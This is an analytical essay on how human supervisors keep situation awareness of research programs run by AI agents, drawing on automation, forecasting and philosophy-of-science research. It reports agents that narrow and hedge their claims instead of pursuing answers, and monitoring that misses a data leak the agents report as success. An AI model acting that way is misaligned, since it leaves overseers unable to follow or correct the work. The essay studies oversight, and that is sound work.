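Even when a question is open, a person can be right or wrong about how open it is. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) rely on this distinction in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, which proposes examining the people responsible for AI-run research. In one of their fictional cases, a test score swings by six points and the engineer doesn't know why. The engineer names three plausible causes, reruns the test and logs the cause as unresolved. When pressed, the engineer admits that the rerun doesn't justify throwing out the first result. The team still passes the audit, because its members know what they did and what they don't know, and mistakes of scientific judgment don't count as failures of understanding.

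By this standard, a supervisor can comprehend line three even if she is wrong about repetition, but not if she believes that the 15-point gain came from better data.

### What happens when people hand over the work

Older research on automation suggests that people who hand over a task lose comprehension before they lose perception. In 1995, Endsley and Esin Kiris published an experiment on the out-of-the-loop problem that used a simulated navigation task and an expert system, a program that recommends decisions by following rules. Some participants made every decision themselves, some shared decisions with the system, and others left decisions entirely to the system. Then the system failed, and all the participants had to decide alone.

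Those who had relied on the system took longer to decide. People who had worked under full automation knew the basic data about as well as those who had worked by hand, but understood less of what the data meant for their goals. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was that they had stopped working out the answer themselves and were only following along. People who kept more control lost less awareness.

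In 2014, Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and two colleagues combined the results of 18 experiments on automation. With more automation, routine performance generally improved and workload fell, but people's situation awareness got worse, and so did their performance when the automation failed. These harms were most likely when the automation selected actions rather than only analysing information.

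The invented program is well past that point, because agents pick the next experiment on every line. If these findings carry over, supervisors would probably keep up with the scores fairly well but lose track of why the agents ran those experiments and what the scores mean together. They would probably also do better if the agents offered them a real choice instead of only reporting what they had done.

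The findings may not carry over in full. Most of the 18 experiments used simplified laboratory tasks, and none lasted close to six weeks. In 2020, Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning reported that the expected trade-off didn't appear when licensed operators worked in a full-scale nuclear power plant simulator, so experienced people in realistic settings may be less vulnerable.

Failures in research can also be harder to notice. When an expert system stops working, everyone can see that a person has to take over, and what matters is how fast they can do it. When line three goes wrong, the agents keep reporting success, so nobody takes over. Once the supervisors notice, they can spend an afternoon catching up. The slower decisions that Endsley and Kiris measured would therefore do little harm in research, but the loss of comprehension could do a lot, because it makes supervisors less likely to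 notice the problem.

Accountability may partly counteract this. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment by Kathleen Mosier and others, in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked the automation more and were less inclined to accept its advice uncritically. Supervisors are accountable by definition, though they may not feel equally accountable for all 2,520 experiments.

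### How much control do people keep?

If keeping control protects comprehension, it matters how many decisions researchers still make. *Atria Dawn* (2026), a report on a language model for research and engineering, has unusually detailed data on this. The team analysed 769 task records from 56 people who worked on the model, along with logs of what their agents did.

People made the final choice in 85.5% of decisions about methods or parameters and in 93.4% of decisions about goals or scope. For methods and parameters, most commonly an agent proposed an option and a person selected it. When a task ran into trouble, people got it moving again in 76% of 588 cases, mostly by adding missing context or diagnosing the problem. They took over the work themselves in less than 1% of cases.

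This is the best evidence that supervisors do perceive and comprehend a research program, since someone who can tell an agent what went wrong presumably understands a fair amount. But it comes from one project and from participants' own accounts of their work. A person can also choose from an agent's list without knowing what the agent left off it. Bodkin and colleagues make a similar objection to company figures on how often people intervene. Someone may intervene because she understands the code, or because the last attempt failed and she wants another.

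The trend is less reassuring than the totals. The median number of agent actions per human prompt rose from 11.0 to 28.5 among 22 participants whom the *Atria Dawn* team followed from 7 August to 4 September 2026. Participants kept their authority, but each decision came to depend on more work than one person could inspect closely. The team warns that researchers might become reviewers who can only approve. Participants also routinely asked agents to report on the state of a run, so they were delegating some of their perception as well as the work.

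### Too much to read

A supervisor can lose track of a program because it produces more than she can read, or because she no longer knows why the work has taken its current direction. These problems have different remedies, though people often conflate them, and much of the recent evidence concerns only one of the two.

The largest body of data concerns the volume of code. Bodkin and colleagues examined 2,135 public code repositories from 224 organisations that develop AI, and compared the first quarter of 2024, before coding agents were common, with the nine months from October 2025 to June 2026. They counted pull requests, which are proposed code changes that others can review before anyone merges them. By the end of that period, at least 17% of pull requests showed traces of AI use, and the amount of code that regular contributors submitted per quarter had risen by a median of 183%.

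Throughout the later period, about 80% of merged changes without detected AI use had a review from another person, much as in early 2024. The rate for changes with detected AI use was typically about eight percentage points lower, but that gap disappears when the repositories are weighted by their number of contributors. However, by June 2026 the number of comments per thousand lines of reviewed code had dropped to 46% of its early 2024 level for changes without detected AI use, and to 36% for those with it.

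Bodkin and colleagues interpret this as reduced attention, but reviewers may be paying about as much attention as before, spread over more code. If a typical contributor submits 2.83 times as much code and each line draws 36% to 46% as many comments as before, that contributor's code still draws 1.0 to 1.3 times as many comments in total. The calculation is rough, because it combines a median for regular contributors with rates for all merged changes, but it is consistent with reviewers working as hard as ever and having too much code to review as closely.

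Human review was much less common for 42 accounts that merged at least 300 pull requests in at least one quarter. Another person reviewed less than 30% of their changes, down from about half in early 2024. The typical figure was 40% among repositories that were active throughout, so some of the fall comes from the mix of repositories entering the sample. The study selected these accounts by volume alone and doesn't show that agents wrote their code.

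None of this measures understanding. A reviewer may understand a change fully and have no comments, or may leave five comments about spacing. Companies may also review their private code differently. Even when code review goes well, people learn what a program does, not which hypothesis an experiment bears on. Someone could approve every line of the code that drew passages from the archive on day 9 without thinking of the test.

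Some researchers have stopped trying to read everything. Bodkin and colleagues quote an OpenAI researcher, posting under the name roon, who says there is no choice but to have one copy of the company's model Astra read another's output. He adds that people were still reading the code one or one and a half model generations ago. Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, describes a stage of AI adoption in which people "steer by intent and monitor by exception", meaning they look only when something seems wrong. Monitoring by exception is a sensible response to volume and would catch a crashed run, but it would miss the leak on line three because nobody treats a welcome result as an exception.

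### Losing the direction of the work

The papers in the study by Kirgis and colleagues confused their readers even though there was very little to read. The researchers took the central questions of two NeurIPS 2026 submissions that were not yet public. They gave each question to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 of model use and money for computing. Authors from the original papers then graded the results as conference reviewers would.

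The agents did all the engineering without help, including debugging machines and running hundreds of experiments. Both papers clearly failed, with grades of 2 and 1 out of 6. David Africa, who reviewed one, wrote that its hedging often obscured "what was actually done and found". Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the other, could not quickly separate what was important from what was noise. Each man had one paper to read, on a question he had studied for months. The agents had already rewritten both papers to make them easier to follow.

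The logs show how the work lost direction. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours, after small, weak experiments, and neither fundamentally changed its approach afterwards. When AI reviewers found serious faults, the agents added caveats and narrowed their claims. As far as the researchers could tell, the agents weren't cheating. Each revision made the paper more accurate without bringing it closer to an answer, so a supervisor who only checked whether the reports were true would have found little to correct.

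The study covers only two papers, and the graders knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Repeating one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol gave similar results, and the researchers plan further tests with newer models. The more important limit for supervision is that the graders saw only the finished papers. Their confusion shows how much an expert can miss when reading a report, but not what they would have missed if they had followed the work from the start.

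There is little testimony from people inside the companies, but it is closer to the supervisor's position. In a 2026 statement on AI risk, quoted by Bodkin and colleagues, the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam wrote that human researchers are "losing the ability and the will to take true ownership" of research driven by models. He says that he barely looks at raw code any more and that his colleagues increasingly depend on the models "even to perceive the world". One of Anthropic's own reports quotes an employee who describes days when everything breaks and "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore".

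These remarks describe both problems. People could be skipping the raw code simply because there is too much of it, and a supervisor who reads only summaries would be expected to rely on models to perceive the world. Someone who has no idea what they have been doing has lost direction, and more time to read might not fix that. Selsam's mention of will raises a problem that the three levels of SA don't cover, because a person who no longer feels that the research is hers may not want to know why line six closed.

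The quotations show that capable researchers can lose track of their own work, but not how many do. Selsam was writing to warn people, the Anthropic employee was describing bad days, and Bodkin and colleagues chose both passages to support their proposal.

People who delegate the work may also learn less from it, which would make the direction harder to recover. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) randomly assigned 52 programmers to complete two short tasks using an unfamiliar Python library, with or without an AI assistant that could write the whole solution if asked. Everyone then took a quiz without AI on the library's concepts and on reading and debugging code that used it.

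The group with the assistant scored 17% lower and wasn't significantly faster. Anthropic, where the research took place, notes that the quiz covered concepts people had used only minutes before. Those who had the assistant write the code and then asked questions until they understood it averaged 86%, compared with 39% for those who delegated the whole job. But about 26 people fell into six patterns of use, so each average comes from very few people. They also chose how to use the assistant, so more careful people may have both asked more questions and scored higher.

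This experiment tested whether people build a mental model, not whether they know a program's state. It lasted about an hour and used a chat assistant instead of agents that work alone for days. Still, *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes the result as common. In controlled experiments, AI help can improve people's immediate performance while leaving their unaided ability unchanged or worse, depending heavily on how they use the AI. Most participants in Shen and Tamkin's study had at least seven years of coding experience, so seniority alone may not protect a supervisor when the question is new to everyone.

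Better summaries and alarms help a supervisor who has too much to read. If she has lost track of where the work is going, she may need to take part in it again, for example by choosing the next experiment in a line of research herself before she looks at the agent's proposal. She also has to do this early enough to affect the work. Each run in Kirgis and colleagues' study took six days, so it could have started and finished between two weekly meetings. The agents had abandoned their best ideas before the first night was over.

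## Can anyone project where a research agenda is heading?

A supervisor who wants to step in before the agents drop their best ideas has to anticipate what the agents will do, which is projection (Level 3). In a research program, projection could mean at least four things, some far easier than others.

### Four things one might project

Suppose somebody asks the three supervisors in week two where line seven is heading. They could predict which experiments the agents will try next, what results its experiments will produce, how much of the program's effort the line will receive in a month, or which questions about it will seem worth asking in a month.

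| What they project | Example | What it depends on | Nearest counterpart in air traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next steps | The agents will rerun the largest model at a slower training speed | The agents' instructions and habits, and the latest results | The next turn on a flight plan |
| Effort | Line seven will get a quarter of all experiments in week six | The supervisors' own decisions | Which routes will be busy this afternoon |
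| Results | The slower speed will raise the score by more than three points | How large models learn | Whether a new type of aircraft will climb as its designers calculated |
| Questions | Nobody will care about training speed, because everyone will be asking about something else | Results and ideas that nobody has yet | None |

An aircraft's path is easier to project than any of these because the controller knows the rule that determines it: distance equals speed multiplied by time. If she misjudges the speed of a 480-knot aircraft by 1%, her projection will be off by 0.4 nautical miles after five minutes, which hardly matters when she has to keep aircraft five miles apart. The error grows steadily, and she can correct it with the next sweep of the radar.

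Nobody has a rule like that for the agents' next steps. A small misjudgment about one result can lead to a completely different experiment, and the experiments after that will differ too. Effort changes more smoothly, but only because the supervisors usually change it a little at a time.

Research supervisors have no rule for calculating what an experiment will find, whereas an air traffic controller can easily calculate when two aircraft will cross. If supervisors could calculate results that easily, they wouldn't need to run the experiment.

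Future questions are even harder to project. In five minutes, the controller will still be asking where the aircraft are and whether they are far enough apart, but the supervisors may not yet have the words for what they will be asking in week six.

### The path and the outcome

Suppose a supervisor has a 0.8 probability of correctly guessing each next experiment on line seven, and that the guesses are independent. Her chance of guessing n experiments in a row is 0.8ⁿ, which is about 0.33 for five experiments and 0.01 for twenty.

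Each line completes five experiments a day. She therefore has a 1 in 3 chance of predicting the next day's work and a 1 in 100 chance of predicting the next four days. Her chance of predicting all 35 experiments in the week before the next meeting is about 1 in 2,500. To have an even chance of getting the whole week right, she would need to guess each experiment correctly 98% of the time.

This estimate is too pessimistic in one respect, because agents often do experiments in a planned series, such as the same run at five training speeds. If the week's 35 experiments form seven such series, and she has a 0.8 chance of guessing each series correctly, her chance of predicting the whole week rises to 21%. But agents also abandon their plans. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, one agent dropped two of its three methods after a few hours.

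More importantly, supervisors usually want to know something general, such as which of the twelve lines of research will survive. They rarely need to know the path the research will take, and many different paths can leave the same line surviving.

Suppose each experiment on line two has a 60% chance of supporting the line's idea, while each experiment on the other eleven lines has a 50% chance. After three weeks, or 105 experiments per line, the supervisors keep the line with the most supporting results. The best possible guess at the exact sequence of results on line two has less than one chance in 10²³ of being right. Yet a forecast that line two will come first would be right about two times in three, or about 87% of the time if the supervisors wait the full six weeks. A blind pick would be right one time in twelve.

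A longer wait makes the path harder to predict but the survivor easier to predict. A forecast of the path has to be right at every step, and because the probabilities multiply, the chance of that falls with each step. Predicting the survivor only requires being right about a total, in which lucky and unlucky results largely cancel out.

The cancelling depends on assumptions that often fail in research. Results don't vary independently if all the lines use the same faulty scoring code. If a single run of the largest model will decide which line survives, there is nothing to average, and the survivor is as hard to predict as that run's result. The calculation shows that the outcome can be predictable, but to predict it, a supervisor has to know that line two is the one with the 60%.

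A person can also predict well which research lines will survive without understanding anything about them. If supervisors usually keep three lines out of twelve, someone who predicts that all twelve will close will usually be right on nine.

### Popper on future knowledge

The best-known argument that research can't be projected comes from Karl Popper, the Austrian-born philosopher of science. He directed it at what he called historicism, the belief that history follows laws from which one can predict its course. McDonough (2021), in *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"*, sets out the five steps of the version in Popper's preface to *The Poverty of Historicism*:

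1. The growth of knowledge strongly influences human history.
2. Nobody can predict by scientific methods how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. So nobody can predict the course of history.
4. So there can't be a theoretical history that resembles theoretical physics.
5. So historicism has a mistaken aim, and it collapses.

The argument depends on its second step, which is that anyone who could state next month's discovery in full, with good reason to believe it, would already have made the discovery. McDonough illustrates the move to the third step with Thomas Malthus, who predicted mass starvation from the trends in population and resources but couldn't take account of what people would later learn about growing food.

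Popper found the second step convincing in itself but admitted that this didn't prove it, and he also offered a formal proof. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he held that no scientific predictor, human or otherwise, can predict its own future results, and concluded that no society can scientifically predict its own future state of knowledge.

This argument applies more directly to questions than to the other three things supervisors might project. The questions that will seem worth asking in week six depend partly on ideas nobody has in week two. In November 1895, Wilhelm Röntgen was experimenting with cathode rays when a screen some distance away began to glow. That morning, nobody could have estimated the chance of discovering X-rays, let alone listed the questions physicists would be asking about them by the new year.

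The argument applies only partly to results. It rules out knowing on Monday what the team will learn on Friday, but the supervisors can still estimate that slower training has a 70% chance of raising the score, because they can describe both possible results in advance. They can't give odds on a result that nobody thought of beforehand, such as Röntgen's.

The argument applies to next steps and effort only indirectly, as it does to history, because both depend on what people learn. The next few experiments on a line of research depend mostly on results that are already in. How the supervisors divide the machines a month from now depends on the results of another 1,680 experiments, so here the argument gets stronger the further ahead they look.

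Popper allowed exceptions, which help explain why air traffic is different. He accepted conditional predictions, which state what will happen if something else happens first, and McDonough notes that he allowed them in economics too. He thought long-range prophecy was possible only for systems that are well isolated, stationary and recurrent. Astronomers can predict eclipses because the solar system meets these conditions. A controller's sector comes fairly close for five minutes. A research program doesn't meet them, because a paper from another laboratory can upset it at any time and the program never returns to the same state.

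Popper's argument concerns a predictor's own future results, so someone else may still be able to predict them. A rival laboratory that ran the same experiment last year could tell the supervisors how it will turn out. Some of what looks like new knowledge to one team already exists elsewhere, perhaps scattered over fifty papers that nobody has read together. Popper's argument doesn't establish how much research is like this, but researchers could find out by asking people to forecast results and checking their answers.

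### Can anyone tell a dead end in advance?

A supervisor may be content not to know what line seven will find, as long as she can tell whether it is making progress. The philosopher Imre Lakatos, who worked in Popper's department at the London School of Economics, tried to define such progress.

Lakatos's "research programmes" are larger than the research programs discussed here. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* describes each as a sequence of theories that share a hard core of central claims, which scientists protect from refutation. When a prediction fails, scientists change the auxiliary hypotheses around the core. A programme is progressive if each new theory predicts facts that its predecessor didn't lead anyone to expect, and some of those predictions come true. It is degenerating if the changes only explain away failures.

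The same test applies to line three, where one supervisor said the score stayed at 40% because the agent had replaced only a tenth of the repeated passages. That explanation is harmless but worth little by itself. It becomes progressive if she also predicts that replacing half of the passages will raise the score to at least 45%, and the agents then find that it does.

Nobody can apply the second half of this test until the results are in. By the 1840s, astronomers had known for years that Uranus wasn't following the path predicted by Newton's theory. Two of them assumed that Newton was right and calculated where an unseen planet would have to be to cause the deviation. Observers looked there and found Neptune. Mercury's orbit also deviated from the predicted path, and in 1859 Urbain Le Verrier, one of the two, again proposed an unseen planet. This time there wasn't one, and the anomaly remained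 until Einstein replaced Newton's theory. Both proposals came from the same research programme, and before anyone searched for the planets, the second looked about as good as the first.

Waiting longer doesn't always make it easier to project where a research agenda is heading. If the Earth moves round the Sun, the nearest stars should appear to shift slightly against the others over a year. Copernicus published his theory in 1543, but astronomers didn't detect this shift until 1838. Anyone who gave up on the theory after two centuries without a detection would have been wrong.

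In *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge* (1970), edited by Lakatos and Musgrave, the philosopher Paul Feyerabend built his objection on this weakness. He argued that Lakatos's standards can guide scientists only if they come with a time limit. Without one, a scientist can always reply that her degenerating programme needs a little longer. But any limit is arbitrary, since the programme might have recovered the day after. Lakatos largely accepted this. He held that a scientist may rationally stay with a degenerating programme as long as she admits how badly it is doing and how big a risk she is taking.

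Feyerabend's objection applies to long-run results, meaning whether the idea behind a line will eventually succeed. It doesn't apply to next steps. Lakatos thought that each programme contains hints about what to try when something goes wrong, such as looking for another planet, and these make the next step easier to guess. The objection doesn't apply to effort either, since an observer may predict quite confidently that the supervisors will close line seven without knowing whether they should. It applies to questions only where they depend on whether an idea will recover.

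Feyerabend showed that no rule can guarantee that a stalled idea is dead, but even where the objection applies, supervisors don't need that guarantee. If one stalled line in twenty recovers, closing a stalled line is usually the right decision, though it will sometimes be a serious mistake. A time limit seemed arbitrary for Newtonian astronomy, but in a six-week program the budget sets one. When the booking on the large machines runs out, the supervisors have to choose, whether or not line seven would have recovered in week nine.

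A bigger difficulty is knowing that the figure is one in twenty. That requires someone to have followed many similar stalled lines of research and kept some of them going after everyone had lost faith in them.

### How well do people forecast results?

Psychologists and economists have asked experts to predict the results of experiments, and the experts do better than one might expect from Popper's argument.

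In 2018, Stefano DellaVigna and Devin Pope published a study in which almost 10,000 people online alternately pressed two keys for ten minutes. The task had 18 versions, with different payments and other incentives. In one, each point earned money for a charity. The researchers told 208 academic experts how three of the versions had turned out and asked them to forecast the average score in the other fifteen.

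The experts' average forecasts correlated at 0.77 with the actual scores and were more accurate than 96% of the individual experts. Highly cited researchers did no better than others.

The supervisors could average their own forecasts, but they shouldn't expect the same benefit. Averaging helps when individual errors point in different directions, and three people who have read the same summary will probably make the same errors. Asking several agents instead may not solve this. *Atria Dawn* warns that agents' shared assumptions may give them correlated blind spots.

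Replication markets test a different kind of forecast: whether a published finding will hold up when somebody repeats the experiment. Participants trade contracts that pay out if it does, so the price serves as an estimate of the probability. Michael Gordon and colleagues combined the data from four such projects in 2021. About half of the 103 findings held up, and the markets had correctly predicted the outcome for 73% of them. This is useful evidence that researchers can tell strong results from weak ones, but the traders only had to judge whether to believe a result that had already been published.

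Language models can now make such forecasts too. Xiaoliang Luo and colleagues tested them on neuroscience with BrainBench, published in *Nature Human Behaviour*. Each question paired a real paper's abstract with a version whose results had been altered, and the task was to pick the real one. The models averaged 81% accuracy and 171 human experts averaged 63%, where guessing would give 50%. Luo and colleagues found no sign that the models had memorised the papers. Still, choosing between two abstracts is easier than predicting what an experiment will find, because one of the abstracts contains the correct result.

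In 2025, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues studied a problem closer to the supervisors' by testing whether a language model could predict which of two competing AI research ideas, such as two methods for getting round a model's safety training, would do better on a set of benchmarks. They trained the model on 6,000 pairs of ideas, let it search for earlier papers, and tested it on 1,585 pairs published after its training data ended. It chose correctly 77% of the time. On a subset about language processing it scored 64%, while 25 human experts scored 49%. Powerful general models of the time, which hadn't had this training, did no better than chance.

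The system scored 64% on unpublished ideas, including some generated by an AI system. That is probably the most relevant figure, because published papers mostly report ideas that worked. A supervisor who used such a system to choose between two lines of research would pick the wrong one more than a third of the time. Over many decisions that is a good deal better than tossing a coin, but it isn't reliable enough to settle her most important decision.

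Results from the natural sciences are less encouraging. SciPredict, a 2026 benchmark, tests predictions of the outcomes of 405 recent experiments in physics, chemistry and biology. Language models got between 14% and 26% right, and human experts about 20%. But the experts could tell which outcomes they were likely to predict correctly. They got about 5% right among the experiments they thought impossible to predict, and about 80% among those they considered most predictable. The models' accuracy hardly varied with their confidence.

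These percentages aren't directly comparable, since some of the tests offered two options and others left the answer open. But the difference between them is consistent with Popper's argument. People and models forecast results fairly well when given a list of possible outcomes, and much less well when they have to come up with the outcome themselves.

These studies tested single steps from a known starting point, and none asked anyone to forecast a chain of experiments in which each depends on the last. The *Atria Dawn* team thinks people still have an advantage at looking further ahead. They say that researchers use experience and intuition to rule out unproductive attempts before there are any results, and that this is difficult for agents to learn. But they report this as an impression from their own project and didn't measure how often the researchers' intuitions were right. Wen and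 colleagues found that human experts were right 49% of the time, which is a reason for some caution.

There is even some evidence about predicting research questions. In 2023, Mario Krenn and colleagues described a competition to predict which pairs of concepts AI researchers would study together for the first time, using a network of about 64,000 concepts from the existing literature. Given one pair that researchers later connected and one that they didn't, the best methods ranked the connected pair higher about nine times in ten. The task is easier than it sounds, because most pairs are poor candidates. Every concept in the network also already had a name, so the competition didn't test whether methods could predict the kind of new question that Popper had in mind.

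Projection therefore seems possible in research, but it produces probabilities, whereas the controller can project a specific position and time. A supervisor who projects well could say that slower training has a 70% chance of helping, and that nobody can yet predict what line nine will find. If the experts in SciPredict are typical, people may be fairly good at telling which outcomes they can predict.

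### When the forecast is also a plan

The supervisors influence much of what they are trying to project. If they predict that line seven will get a quarter of all experiments in week six, they can make the prediction true by assigning that many experiments to it. And if they close line six because they expect it to come to nothing, they will never learn whether they were right.

A forecast can also prove false because people act on it. McDonough points out that capitalists could read Marx's account of how capitalism would collapse and change their practices to prevent it. Similarly, a supervisor's warning that line two will run out of machine time on Thursday is useful if it leads her colleagues to book more and avoid the shortage.

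An air traffic controller projects conflicts in order to prevent them, so when she does her job, those projections don't come true. But she can easily distinguish what will happen if she does nothing from what will happen if she stops one aircraft's climb. Supervisors of a research program tend to confuse these two kinds of projection, because they make dozens of small decisions a week and seldom ask what would have happened without them.

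David Bryant's CECA loop (critique, explore, compare, adapt) is a model of military command that treats the plan as part of situation awareness. Bryant proposed it in *Modernizing Our Cognitive Model* (2004) to replace the popular OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act), which a US Air Force officer had derived from air combat in Korea. Bryant objected that the OODA loop portrays commanders as only reacting to events.

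The CECA loop starts with a plan, which Bryant describes as a series of intended states, each with its own time, that lead to a desired end. The supervisors might decide that ideas from all twelve lines should be tested on a large model by day 14. Four lines should remain by day 28, and one explanation should have survived a serious attempt to refute it by day 42.

To critique the plan, the supervisors ask what would make it unworkable. For example, if the largest model's score varies by five points when the agents repeat an identical run, no comparison between lines will show a three-point effect. To explore, they find out how much the score varies, perhaps by having the agents repeat one run ten times. Bryant also allows for passive monitoring, with a filter to keep out irrelevant data. The supervisors then compare the actual state with the intended one. If only nine lines have tried a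 large model by day 14, they can adapt by ignoring the difference, changing how they pursue their goals, or changing the goals.

Bryant thought evidence against a plan is more valuable than evidence for it, because only evidence against it gives people a reason to change what they are doing. If a supervisor only projects forward from the present each Monday, her expectations can shift with events, and she may never notice that the program is two weeks behind.

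The loop works best for effort, which the supervisors control. It also lets them check results against what they expected, provided they wrote their expectations down. It is much less useful for questions. Bryant allows commanders to change their goals when events invalidate the plan's most basic assumptions, but a supervisor may want to change the question even when the plan is going perfectly, because something more interesting has come up.

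His filter could make this harder. The later journal version, *Rethinking OODA*, repeats Bryant's warning that people who let a plan decide what information they look for may miss an important, unanticipated factor. He considered such surprises at least as undesirable as too much information, but researchers hope for some surprises. A filter based on Röntgen's plans for that day would probably have discarded the glowing screen that led him to discover X-rays.

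Bryant supported the loop with findings from cognitive psychology but didn't test whether commanders who use it do better, so it is more a sensible proposal than an established result. There is also good evidence that plans make poor forecasts. In a 1994 study by Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross, students' best guesses of how long they would need to finish their theses averaged 34 days. They took 56 on average, and only about three in ten finished within the time they had predicted. The researchers also found that people who forecast when somebody else would finish didn't share this optimism. A supervisor who wants to know when line seven will be done might therefore get a better estimate from a colleague who doesn't run it.

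### When a trend stops

*Situation awareness errors in anesthesia and critical care* reproduces Endsley's classification of errors, which lists two kinds at the level of projection. People may lack an adequate mental model, or they may project current trends too far. In research, the first can easily lead to the second, because someone who doesn't know why a score is rising has little except the trend to base a forecast on.

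Popper criticised the same habit in historians. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains his distinction between a law, which holds universally, and a trend, which describes only what has happened so far and may change or reverse when the conditions behind it change. The controller projects from something close to a law, while the supervisor who sees that line four has gained two points a week has only a trend. If line four is now at 40%, it would reach 100% in thirty weeks at that rate, so the trend must end by then, but the chart doesn't show when.

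AI research also has trends that are almost as reliable as laws. In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI said it had accurately predicted one measure of the finished model's performance, its text-prediction error, using models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power. But the same report shows a trend reversing on a task that asked whether a bet had been sensible given the odds, regardless of the outcome. Earlier models had got worse at this task as they got larger, but GPT-4 got almost every question right. The three supervisors' own program is about a similar break between small models and large ones.

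A supervisor can also mistake luck for a trend. Suppose half of the variation between the lines' weekly scores comes from lasting differences and half from chance. A line six points above average this week should then, on average, be only three points above it next week. Supervisors who move machines to whichever line did best will regularly be disappointed, and they may blame the extra experiments for a decline that would have happened anyway.

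People shouldn't always expect trends to fade, because they can underestimate growth as well as overestimate it. Investors tend to expect high returns after a good run, but in laboratory studies, people who extend a rising line by eye usually draw it too flat. In experiments published in 1975, Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria found that people badly underestimate growth that speeds up over time, even when they can see the earlier numbers. If the benefit of slower training doubles with each larger model, a supervisor who has learned to distrust trends may end the research too early. Finding out why the score is rising would help her more, because then she could say what would make it stop.

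## Could situation awareness of a research program be measured?

A supervisor may feel sure she knows why line four is gaining two points a week and still be wrong. The program's results won't show whether she is right, so someone has to ask her questions and score her answers. Human-factors researchers have done this with pilots and air traffic controllers since the 1980s, but their methods rely heavily on simulators.

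### Stopping the task to ask

The best-known freeze probe is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), which Endsley introduced in 1988. Researchers stop the simulator, blank the displays, and ask the person questions about the situation. Her score is the share of her answers that match the simulator's record.

Smith, Endsley and Clark (2025) describe a recent version in *Predicting Situation Awareness from Physiological Signals*. (This Endsley is Tristan, not Mica.) Thirty-one people each spent 24 minutes in a simulated cockpit, where they watched for faults, took over from a failing autopilot, answered radio calls and pumped fuel between tanks. The simulation stopped twelve times, at intervals the participants couldn't predict. At each stop they answered 18 yes-or-no questions, six for each level of SA, from a bank of 91. A perception question might be whether a certain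 pump was on. A comprehension question might be whether the fuel in a tank was rising or falling, which depends on every pump connected to it. A projection question might be whether the tank would fall below its limit in the next 30 seconds.

To write such questions, researchers usually begin with a goal-directed task analysis, in which they interview experts about the goals of a job, the decisions those goals require and the information each decision needs. Green, Armstrong and Mantua (2023), in *Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing*, warn that this takes a lot of time and effort. It would take more in a research program, because one surprising result can change the program's goals and make many of the questions irrelevant.

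Stopping the task to ask questions would be the easy part of the measurement. In the invented program, an experiment finishes every 24 minutes on average, so supervisors could answer questions for ten minutes without missing much. Nobody can pause real aircraft, though, which is why Smith and colleagues call the method infeasible in many real operations.

The simulator's record, which holds the true state of everything at the moment of the freeze, is harder to replace. A research log shows whether a run crashed but not whether the idea behind line seven is failing. An experimenter can also compare thirty people on similar simulated flights, whereas each research program happens once, with its own supervisors.

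Hiding the displays would also show less about a supervisor than about a pilot. A pilot often has to act on what she already knows, so her answers with the screens blank are a fair guide to what she would have acted on. A supervisor can open the dashboard before almost any decision, so if she can't recall line eight's score with it closed, she may have had no reason to memorise it.

### Asking while people work

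The Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), which Francis Durso and colleagues developed in the 1990s, leaves the displays on while the operator answers questions. She gets a signal that a question is waiting and accepts the question when she has a moment. The experimenter then measures how long she takes to answer correctly. Someone who knows the answer, or knows exactly where to look, replies sooner than someone who has to search. This fits the view of Chiappe and colleagues that a person can be aware of something by knowing where to find it quickly.

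In a control room, a delay of a few seconds probably means that the operator had to search for the answer. A supervisor who takes 40 minutes may also be searching, but she may be checking her answer or doing something else. Response time can even favour the wrong person, because a supervisor who remembers last week's state of line four, and happens still to be right, will answer faster than a colleague who checks.

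### Asking people to rate themselves

The Situational Awareness Rating Technique (SART) has no right answers at all. After a task, people rate the demands on their attention, how much attention they had available (the supply) and how well they understood the situation. In the short version, each rating runs from 1 to 7, and the score is

SA = understanding − (demand − supply)

A research group could use SART without a simulator or an answer key, but the scores could be badly misleading. In the data leak on line three, test questions got into the training data. On day 15, the supervisors are delighted by a 15-point gain, and one of them might rate her understanding 6, demand 3 and supply 5, for a score of 8. On day 29, the team discovers the leak, and she might rate her understanding 3, demand 6 and supply 4, for a score of 1, even though she now knows far more about line three.

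Green and colleagues report that even on shorter tasks, SART predicts overall performance only weakly and doesn't predict how well people answer objective questions. Critics have long said that it mostly measures workload. Ratings that people give after a mission also depend on their memory of it, which would be a much bigger problem after six weeks.

Smith and colleagues tried to measure situation awareness without asking people questions, by predicting their freeze-probe scores from brain activity, eye movements, heartbeat, breathing and sweating. On data not used to fit the statistical models, the predictions accounted for about 36% of the variation in total scores, but for essentially none of the variation in comprehension. Even if supervisors agreed to wear the sensors for six weeks, the method would miss comprehension, which research groups most need to measure.

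### Do the scores predict anything?

Some critics think the concept of SA is flawed, however it is measured. In 1995 John Flach warned against the circular reasoning of inferring a loss of SA from an error and then blaming the error on that loss. Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel went further in 2004 and called SA a folk model, an everyday label that seems to explain errors but that no evidence could refute.

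Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens replied in 2008 that measures of situation awareness can fail. If people who score well on a freeze probe perform the task no better than people who score badly, the measure's prediction was false. This is a good reply as long as someone keeps track of how often such predictions fail.

Endsley published a meta-analysis, online in 2019 and in print in 2021, that seemed to show SA passing this test easily. She reported average correlations between SA scores and performance of 0.46 for SAGAT, 0.41 for SPAM and 0.53 for questions asked at the end of a trial, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

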